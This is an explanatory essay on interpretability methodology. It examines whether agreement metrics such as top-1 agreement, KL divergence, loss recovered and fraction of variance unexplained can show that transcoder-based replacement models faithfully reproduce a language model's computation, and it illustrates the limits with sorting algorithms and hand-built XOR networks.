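# Can one agreement metric show that an interpretability method preserves a model's semantics?

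## What it means to preserve a model's semantics

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its inputs. A network's internals are hard to read, so many methods build a replacement model, a simpler or more readable model that researchers run in place of the original network or one of its parts. Researchers then report an agreement metric, a single score for how closely the two match on a set of inputs. To say that a method preserves the model's semantics is a stronger claim. It means that the method's account matches what the original model represents and computes, as well as what it outputs.

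Some interpretability methods replace part of a language model with a more readable version, and researchers sometimes report how often the replacement agrees with the original. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made such replacements to study how Qwen-3 models handle stored facts about a user. In the smallest model, the original and the replacement gave the same most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) on 98.7% of test prompts, which works out to 148 of 150, with 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks. The researchers had detected no internal circuit in this model for two of the tasks, extracting a fact and answering from memory. They concluded from the high agreement that a poor replacement was not the reason.

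The 98.7% figure shows only how often the two models rank the same token first on those prompts, at one position in the text. A conclusion about circuits also requires the assumption that the parts of the replacement model correspond to parts of the original.

### How a replacement model fits inside the original

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In between, it holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and updates that vector layer by layer. These intermediate values are the model's activations. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable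 LLM Feature Circuits*, write the MLP step at layer $l$ as

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the residual stream after attention and $x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)}$ is what the next layer receives. Because the MLP only adds a vector to the total, a researcher can remove it and insert any other function that takes the same input and returns a vector of the same length. The rest of the model runs on as before.

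The reason is that single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that they take to represent one concept each. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature in the small language model GPT-2 for which the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames.

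A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target: it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues,

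$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $z$ lists how active each feature is, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. For an SAE, the target in the error term would be $x$ itself.

Features often persist across several layers, and one transcoder per layer then finds the same feature again and again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to avoid this. A CLT feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

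$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the feature activations at layer $\ell'$.

Once researchers have identified features, they can trace circuits, which are groups of connected features that produce a particular behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the traced circuit led from Dallas through a feature for Texas to the answer "Austin". Šekrst and Geld point out that such a circuit primarily explains the replacement model. It holds for the original model only if the replacement is faithful.

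How often the original and replacement models agree depends on how the CLT is inserted. In a full replacement, the CLT's predictions replace every MLP output, so errors at one layer affect the input to the next. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer test model matched the original's most probable token on 50% of prompts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites about that figure. A local replacement model is built for a single prompt. Researchers run the original on that prompt, hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and add back at each layer whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. By construction, the outputs then match exactly on that prompt.

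The choice of prompts also matters, so the 50% and 98.7% figures are not directly comparable. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy cases. In one of Mao and colleagues' three memory tasks, the next token had to begin one of four permitted commands.

### Same outputs, same states, same steps

"The replacement preserves the model" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the replacement gives the same outputs as the original. A stronger meaning is that its intermediate states also carry the same information. The strongest, mechanistic faithfulness, is that it reaches its outputs by the same causal steps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), similarly grades evidence about language models as behavioural, representational or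 mechanistic.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting algorithms to show how much these readings can differ. Given the list 4, 3, 1, 2, insertion sort builds a sorted stretch at the front and inserts each new number into it, which gives 3 4 1 2, then 1 3 4 2, then 1 2 3 4. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next place, which gives 1 3 4 2, then 1 2 4 3, then 1 2 3 4. The two algorithms take different steps, but their final outputs agree on 100% of lists.

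The two algorithms give different results if we overwrite the number in first place with a 9 after each one's first step and let it continue. Insertion sort ends with 1 2 9 4, since it moves later numbers past the 9. Selection sort ends with 9 2 3 4, since it never returns to a place it has filled. Someone who explained insertion sort by describing selection sort would predict every normal output correctly but get this one wrong.

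Cognitive scientists face the same problem when they compare people with machines. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, a 2026 article, uses vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis to explain that two systems can align at the computational level, by solving the same task, but differ at the algorithmic level, in the representations and procedures they use. Šekrst and Geld conclude that, for CLTs, a test on outputs can distinguish two mechanisms only where their outputs differ.

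Matching the intermediate states narrows the gap, but how much a match shows depends on how it is measured. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained sparse components to capture how the MLPs of a mathematics model had changed after further training for step-by-step reasoning. They scored outputs and internal states separately. For the internal states, they measured the numerical distance to the reasoning model's own activations. They also built hybrids, with some layers from the replacement and the others from the reasoning model, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. When they left out a training term that rewarded good behaviour in such hybrids, the numerical distance stayed low, but the hybrids' output probabilities moved much further from the reasoning model's. Two activation vectors can evidently be close together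 and still differ in something that later layers depend on.

Even if a model's states contain all the information, the model may not use it. A network could learn "Dallas, capital, Austin" as a single association and also happen to activate a Texas feature. It would give the right answer, and anyone inspecting its states would find Texas in them, but Texas would play no part in producing "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The same swap would not change the hypothetical network's answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that a statement such as "this circuit computes this function" is a claim about causal influence, and that the evidence offered for such claims often supports a different claim.

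### Whether the names fit

A readable account also includes labels. A person or a language model reads the text on which a feature is active and gives the feature a label such as "Texas". Whether that label fits is a separate claim from all the others, and the agreement metric can't test it because the replacement model runs without the labels. One could shuffle them at random without changing the score. Training doesn't ensure that labels fit either, since, as Šekrst and Geld note, SAE training rewards reconstruction from few features whether or not a person can make sense of them.

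Ameisen and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own work. They plotted the activity of features that Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT uses for addition over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. From text examples alone, they had thought it meant "the sum ends in 5", because 5 came next in those examples. But 7 + 8 also ends in 5, and a feature for 6 and 9 should not be active there. Arithmetic made the error easy to find. They expected labelling to be less accurate for features such as those involved in refusing a request, because nobody can plot every possible input for them.

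In their evaluation, Ameisen and colleagues treat the interpretability of features, the sufficiency of the traced graph to explain the output, and mechanistic faithfulness as separate factors. They write that it is "difficult to distill this question to one number".

### Modelling representation and modelling computation

Olah's August 2025 note traces the present concern to a change of tools. In 2024, researchers began to move from SAEs to transcoders because transcoders made circuits much easier to follow. Olah thinks the field, himself included, underrated the consequences of this change. An SAE models representation. The original MLP still does the computing, and the SAE only re-expresses a vector that the MLP has already produced. A poor dictionary may make the computation hard to understand, but Olah holds that it does not mislead anyone about what the activations contain as long as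 its features are readable and account for the activations. A transcoder instead models computation by taking over the MLP's work, and its features describe which inputs cause which outputs. That description can be false even when every feature is readable and the error on ordinary text is low, and a false mechanism may produce different outputs from the true one on unfamiliar inputs.

This leniency towards SAEs covers only claims about what an activation contains. A claim that an SAE feature *controls* some capability is causal, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* observes, and it needs the same kind of support as a claim about a circuit.

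There is also reason to think that transcoders cannot depart too far from the original model's computation. Each one has to predict its own layer's true output after a single step, so differences have little room to build up. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to match their memory after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. This requirement would have separated the two algorithms above, which already differ after the first step. But it does not rule out every difference, and Olah builds a small example in which a transcoder memorises an input that the original handles by a general rule. He presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

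CLTs loosen the constraint further, because a feature from an early layer can supply part of a late layer's output directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the CLT a different causal structure from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features running through several layers, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The CLT collapsed the Copenhagen chain into features at layer 1 and no longer showed the reinforcement. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the original model if that model does rely on the reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues state that even a CLT with zero error on its training data could have learned a fundamentally different function.

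### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers scored explanations by their agreement with the original model before transcoders existed. They explained opaque classifiers with surrogate models, such as decision trees and lists of rules, and used "fidelity" for a surrogate's accuracy in reproducing the original's decisions. Top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same most probable output, is the same measure applied to language models.

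Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state the underlying assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found this assumption in the literature and did not defend it. The sorting example shows that identical predictions don't imply identical reasoning, since different procedures produced the same outputs. The converse is safer, because if the replacement's output differs from the original's, the two cannot have gone through all the same steps. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against a replacement than a high score is for it.

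The same paper separates faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human opinions of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

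When designers describe a model as "inherently interpretable", Jacovi and Goldberg treat the label as a claim to verify, with the same tests as for any other explanation. Researchers once put attention mechanisms in this class because they thought attention weights show which words a model relies on, but later experiments cast doubt on that view. Similarly, a transcoder's sparse features make the replacement model easier to read, but how well they describe the original model remains to be tested.

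Jacovi and Goldberg thought such tests were more useful for measuring how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which region of inputs, than for giving an all-or-nothing verdict. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails.

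## What agreement metrics measure and what they leave out

An agreement metric needs a set of inputs, something to compare on each input, and a rule for combining the comparisons into one number. Researchers make these choices differently, and a replacement model can score well under one set of choices and badly under another.

### Top-1 agreement and KL divergence

Let $p_i$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token on input $i$, and $q_i$ the replacement's. Over $N$ inputs,

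$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_i(v) = \arg\max_v q_i(v)\big]$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and the bracket counts 1 when both models rank the same token first and 0 otherwise. An input can be one position per prompt or every position in a long text. How confident either model is makes no difference to the score.

KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) uses the whole distribution. On one input it is

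$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

and researchers usually report the mean over inputs. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are equal, and it has no upper limit: it becomes very large when the replacement almost rules out a token that the original thinks likely.

Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Replacement A gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). It has the same top token, but its three KL terms are about −0.34, 1.02 and 0.60, which add up to 1.28 nats. Replacement B gives (0.39, 0.41, 0.20). Its top token is different, but its KL divergence is about 0.03 nats. A is therefore better by top-1 agreement, while B is better by KL divergence.

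Which result matters depends on what the replacement is for. A program that always picks the most probable token would pick the same one with A as with the original, but a different one with B. A program that samples from the probabilities would pick the first token half the time with the original, 39% of the time with B and 98% of the time with A. Someone studying how the model divides probability between two candidate answers would learn little from A, because A gives almost all of it to one of them.

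KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. The formula above weights each token by the original's probability. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ lowers A's divergence from 1.28 to 0.60, because A assigns so little probability to the two tokens it gets wrong. Very different patterns of error can also produce nearly the same mean KL. If 99 inputs have a divergence of 0.001 and one has a divergence of 3, the mean is 0.031, about the same as if B's mild error occurred on every input.

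### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the token that actually came next in a text, so lower is better. To test a replacement for one component, researchers insert it into the model, measure the loss on a body of text, and rescale the result:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{repl}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

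Here $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss when the component is ablated with nothing useful put in its place. A score of 100% means the modified model predicts text as well as the original, and 0% means the replacement is no better than the ablation.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the replacement is 3.2, then against a baseline of 12, roughly the loss from guessing uniformly among 160,000 tokens, the score is 8.8/9, or 97.8%. Against a baseline of 5, the same replacement scores 1.8/2, or 90%. Ablating a component by setting it to zero often gives a higher baseline, and so a better score, than setting it to its average value.

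In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original vector, the loss recovered was 98.2%, measured against a baseline that sets the residual stream to zero. Yet the modified model had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The baseline wipes out everything the earlier layers have computed, so its loss is very high, and even a very poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference between that loss and the original model's.

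Gao and colleagues considered the compute comparison more natural. It also involves a choice of scale. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest gap in loss becomes a large ratio in compute. The 98.2% and the 10% describe the same loss, but a reader who knew only the 98.2% would think that almost nothing was missing.

Loss recovered has another weakness that no choice of baseline can fix, because loss compares each model with the text rather than with the other model. Suppose the original assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the actual next tokens in two passages, while the replacement assigns 0.2 and 0.8. Their average losses are identical, so the loss recovered is 100%, although the models behave differently on both passages. KL divergence would reveal the difference, and Gao and colleagues measured it alongside the loss.

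### Fraction of variance unexplained

The metrics so far use the model's final output. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares activations at the place where the replacement goes in:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|_2^2}$$

Here $y$ is the original activation vector, $\hat{y}$ is the replacement's version, and $\bar{y}$ is the mean activation. The averages run over tokens. A perfect replacement scores 0, one that always returns the mean scores 1, and a worse one can score above 1. The numerator and denominator are averaged separately, so tokens with unusually large activations can dominate the result. Gao and colleagues used this ratio, which they called normalised error, after scaling every vector to the same length, which evens out the tokens' weights.

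*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) includes essentially the same ratio in the training objective for its transcoders. These were trained for FLUX.1, a model that generates images by removing noise in several steps. MLP outputs in that model differ by an order of magnitude from block to block, and dividing by the variance puts the blocks on a common scale. The average covers the denoising steps as well as the inputs.

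The meaning of a score depends on what $y$ is. For an SAE on the residual stream, $y$ is everything the later layers receive. For a transcoder, $y$ is the output of one MLP, which is only part of what the model adds to the residual stream. A reconstruction with an FVU of 0.1 can therefore degrade the model's output more in the first case than in the second.

FVU also weights each direction in the activations by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. A replacement that copies the first perfectly and drops the second has an FVU of 1/101, or about 1%. If the later layers depend on the second direction to detect whether a sentence is negated, the replacement loses that information despite its low FVU.

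Gao and colleagues found that the two kinds of metric do not always agree. Among SAEs of a single type with a fixed number of active features, KL divergence fell consistently as reconstruction error fell. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training, and it differed between types of SAE. In GPT-2, SAEs that keep only the $k$ most active features increased the loss less than other types with the same reconstruction error. FVU and KL can even rank methods in opposite orders, as they did in the comparison of transcoders with neurons described in the section on derivative and retraining tests.

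Ameisen and colleagues report both kinds of score for their largest CLT for the 18-layer test model. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, averaged over layers, and its top-1 agreement, described earlier, was 50%. Even allowing for the hard prompts in the agreement test, "88.5% of the variance explained" would give a reader a very different impression from "half of the top tokens right".

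A perfect score doesn't guarantee useful features either. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector. It would then be as sparse as possible and reconstruct every vector exactly, so FVU and KL would be 0, and top-1 agreement and loss recovered would be 100%. But the dictionary would just be a list of vectors, which wouldn't show which concepts the model uses or how they combine.

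### Replacement and completeness scores

An attribution graph maps how a local replacement model produces its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and candidate output tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. The error nodes make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly, so attribution graphs need a different kind of score. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the output the graph traces to features and how much to reconstruction errors.

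They begin with the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Let $A_{ts}$ be the resulting share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total over all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the total strength of the paths that run from the input tokens to the output:

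$$R = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},\,e}$$

Multiple candidate outputs are weighted by their probabilities. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that starts at one leaves everything before that node unexplained and lowers $R$.

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node $t$ that receives input, it takes the share that does not come directly from errors, and averages these shares with a weight $w_t$ for the node's influence on the output:

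$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\big(1 - \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} A_{ts}\big)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

In a chain where each node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8 raised to the number of steps, so it falls from 0.64 for two steps to 0.41 for four.

Something similar happens with real graphs. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found nearly equal completeness scores for a CLT (0.80) and ordinary per-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. As in the chain, this gap may reflect path length, since graphs from per-layer transcoders have longer paths. On the Copenhagen prompt described earlier, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. The CLT's higher replacement score may therefore come partly from collapsing several steps into one,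 which may not match the original model's mechanism.

Both scores also depend on what the graph contains. With attention patterns fixed, the graph shows which information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there, and this omission lowers neither score. With absolute values, two large contributions of opposite sign both count as strong influence, even if they cancel.

Ameisen and colleagues average the two scores over a set of ordinary text prompts, using complete graphs. People read smaller graphs, because complete ones are too large to follow. When the researchers remove weak nodes, they count the removed nodes as errors, so the complete graph's score is too high for the smaller graph shown in a paper. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter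 setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

### Averages over many inputs

Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are requests that the original model refuses. A replacement model that agrees with the original on every input except these 100 has a top-1 agreement of 99%. A second replacement with 100 errors scattered evenly over the whole set also scores 99%. The first replacement is wrong on every input that matters for studying refusals, but only a separate score for each class of input would show this.

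Small test sets make this worse because they may not contain the rare class. If a class makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of missing it, and a sample of 50 has a 61% chance.

The agent-memory study by Mao and colleagues uses samples of this size. They compared Qwen-3 models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the available transcoders were of two types, so a difference between the sizes could have come from the transcoders. To check this, they measured top-1 agreement and KL divergence on 150 prompts per model and averaged the results over the three memory tasks. They computed KL from only the 100 highest-scoring tokens.

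| Model size | Top-1 agreement | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The difference between 98.7% and 97.3% is two prompts out of 150. If the prompts were a random sample, 148 matches would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 95% to almost 100%. The average over tasks also doesn't show which tasks the mismatches came from. If both of the smallest model's mismatches came from one task, agreement on that task's 50 prompts was 96%.

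The interpretation of the agreement scores also depends on which replacement model Mao and colleagues tested. In their circuit tracing, they add the reconstruction errors back at every layer, as Ameisen and colleagues do. They don't specify in their description of the agreement test whether they included the errors there too. If they did, the outputs would match almost by construction, and we could learn very little about the transcoders from the high scores.

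Even taken at face value, the scores cannot rule out that the transcoders contributed to the smallest model's missing circuits. Mao and colleagues looked for circuits by setting ten features to zero and comparing the drop in the probability of the model's preferred token with the drop from zeroing ten random features in the same layers. In the smallest model, the difference between the two drops was 0.259 for deciding how to update the memory. It was 0.004 for extracting facts and 0.012 for answering from memory, neither distinguishable from zero.

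Agreement depends on the sum of all the features' contributions, but the effect of ablating ten features depends on how the transcoder divides that sum. A transcoder could reproduce an MLP very well and still spread one computation over a hundred features, so that removing ten of them would do little. The number of features ablated did matter in the larger models. For fact extraction in the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap rose from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred. The smallest model extracted some facts correctly, with a recall of 54%, and Mao and colleagues found its features for this task spread over ten layers, so its computation may be too dispersed for the test to detect. They define "no detectable signal" narrowly, as no detectable causal contribution in the MLP pathway they traced, which fits the evidence better than a broader claim would.

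### Scores on a single input

Looking at inputs one by one avoids the problem of averages, but single scores can be misleading too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits made up of connections, or edges, between the components of the original model. To test a circuit, they compare two inputs such as "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. Let $M(x)$ be the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs on input $x$. The behaviour to explain is the change in $M$ from the plural input $x_0$ to the singular input $x_1$:

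$$Q = M(x_1) - M(x_0)$$

They calculate $Q$ once for the whole model and once for the circuit. For the circuit, they hold all the other edges at the values they had on $x_0$. The circuit's unfaithfulness is

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|$$

with 0 as the best value. For one pair of sentences in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267. When Wu and colleagues allowed more edges, which ought to help, the score shot up to about 80.

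They traced most such extremes to the denominator of $U$, which is the whole model's behaviour. If the model's behaviour is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.021, they differ by 0.02 and $U$ is 20. If the model's behaviour is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.3, the difference is ten times as large, but $U$ is 0.4. Across their samples, the worst scores occurred where the behaviour was close to zero, while the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where the behaviour was strong. A very bad score on one input therefore doesn't show that the circuit has failed. A good score doesn't show much either, because the same pair of sentences can produce scores of 0.267 and 80 depending on the size of the circuit.

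Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign, but their explanation suggests that it isn't all an artefact of division. When the behaviour is weak, importance is spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total importance. They still find the score useful for tracking one circuit as it grows, but advise against using it to compare different inputs.

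They also found a reason to distrust averages over a whole task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, sentences built on different templates used different circuits. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. So a single score for "the subject-verb agreement circuit" depends on how many sentences of each kind are in the test set. Random seeds are another source of variation, discussed in the section on choosing tests.

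### Metrics that rank explanations in opposite orders

Researchers who explain single predictions ran into conflicting metrics well before attribution graphs existed. Their explanations typically score the importance of each part of the input or pick out a few words as the "rationale" for the prediction. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for image explanations and found that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. In 2022, Chan, Kong and Liang compared metrics by how often each one preferred a faithful explanation to a random one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reviews this work and points out that a metric can be reliable in this sense without measuring the right thing for a given use.

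They split a faithfulness score into three choices. Let $s$ be the model's score for the output to be explained, $x$ the input and $e$ the explanation. Then

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered versions of the input to try. The assessment $\ell$ scores the explanation using the model's response to each one. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by taking the mean and sometimes by computing a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

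Three of the metrics are enough to show the conflict. Infidelity is the mean squared error of importance scores as predictions of how far the model's score will fall when parts of the input change. Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation picks out and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better for both. Comprehensiveness removes those features and measures the same fall, but higher is better.

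Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has an input with four features and a model score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of importance scores and calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two highest-scoring features in each set.

| Importance scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
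|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but scores worst on the other two metrics because the features work in combination. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, whereas features 3 and 4 alone give 6. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so this isn't a strange model.

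Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreement among the metrics doesn't have to mean two of them are wrong, because an explanation can be read as more than one claim. "These two words are the reason" can mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Each reading has its own correct test, so a score can't be interpreted until someone chooses a reading based on how people will use the explanation.

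Their main example is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The division is mathematically sound, but the notice would give an applicant whose credit use was misreported no reason to check that figure.

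The framework covers explanations of single predictions and does not formally extend to replacement models, but similar choices arise there. Replacements A and B swapped ranks because the assessment changed from matching the top token to comparing whole distributions, while the input and the averaging stayed the same. In the refusal example, the result depended on which inputs were compared and how they were combined.

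All eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues analysed judge an explanation by the model's output scores on the original and altered inputs. They mention a rival idea of faithfulness, on which an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. No choice of comparisons, assessment or aggregation within their formula would test this.

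## Why matching outputs does not settle how a model computes

Suppose that two mechanisms, $M_1$ and $M_2$, would both produce exactly the outputs $O$ that a researcher has observed. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the observation:

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid O)}{P(M_2\mid O)} = \frac{P(O\mid M_1)}{P(O\mid M_2)}\cdot\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

Both mechanisms predict $O$ with certainty, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing more inputs doesn't help if the mechanisms agree on those too. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Outputs can still rule out mechanisms that would have produced something else, but choosing among the remaining ones requires something more, such as a preference for simple explanations or evidence from inside the model.

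Several different computations can always produce the outputs observed in a test. For any finite test set, one of them is a table that stores the right output for each input. Some computations produce the same outputs on every possible input, as the two sorting algorithms did.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Researchers who study CLTs set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they would know exactly how it works. It takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four units:

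$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1. If a is false and b is true, $f$ is 1. If a and b are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. So $e+f$ equals "a XOR b", and $g+h$ equals "c XOR d". The last unit adds these two sums and subtracts 1, so the result is positive only if both XORs are true.

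A different network can do the job in one step:

$$y'=\sum_{s,t\,\in\,\{-1,+1\}}\text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

Each of its four units recognises one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, so the network works like a lookup table. It never computes whether a and b differ as a separate step. This lookup is a hand-written illustration, not the result of training a CLT on the first network. The section on tests on models whose computation is known describes that result.

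The two networks agree on all 16 combinations of true and false. They also agree on every input with values between −1 and 1. To prove this, let $u=|a-b|$ and $v=|c-d|$, which are both at most 2 in this range. At most one of the lookup's units is active, and its output is $\text{ReLU}(u+v-3)$. In the two-step network, $e+f=\text{ReLU}(u-1)$ and $g+h=\text{ReLU}(v-1)$. If $u$ and $v$ are both at least 1, the last unit computes $(u-1)+(v-1)-1$, which equals $u+v-3$. If one of them is below 1, its pair of units contributes nothing and the other pair contributes at most 1, so both networks output 0.

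| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f + g + h | Two-step output | Lookup output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e to h set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher could test a million random inputs from this range and find no error. Every score in the previous section that compares outputs would be perfect.

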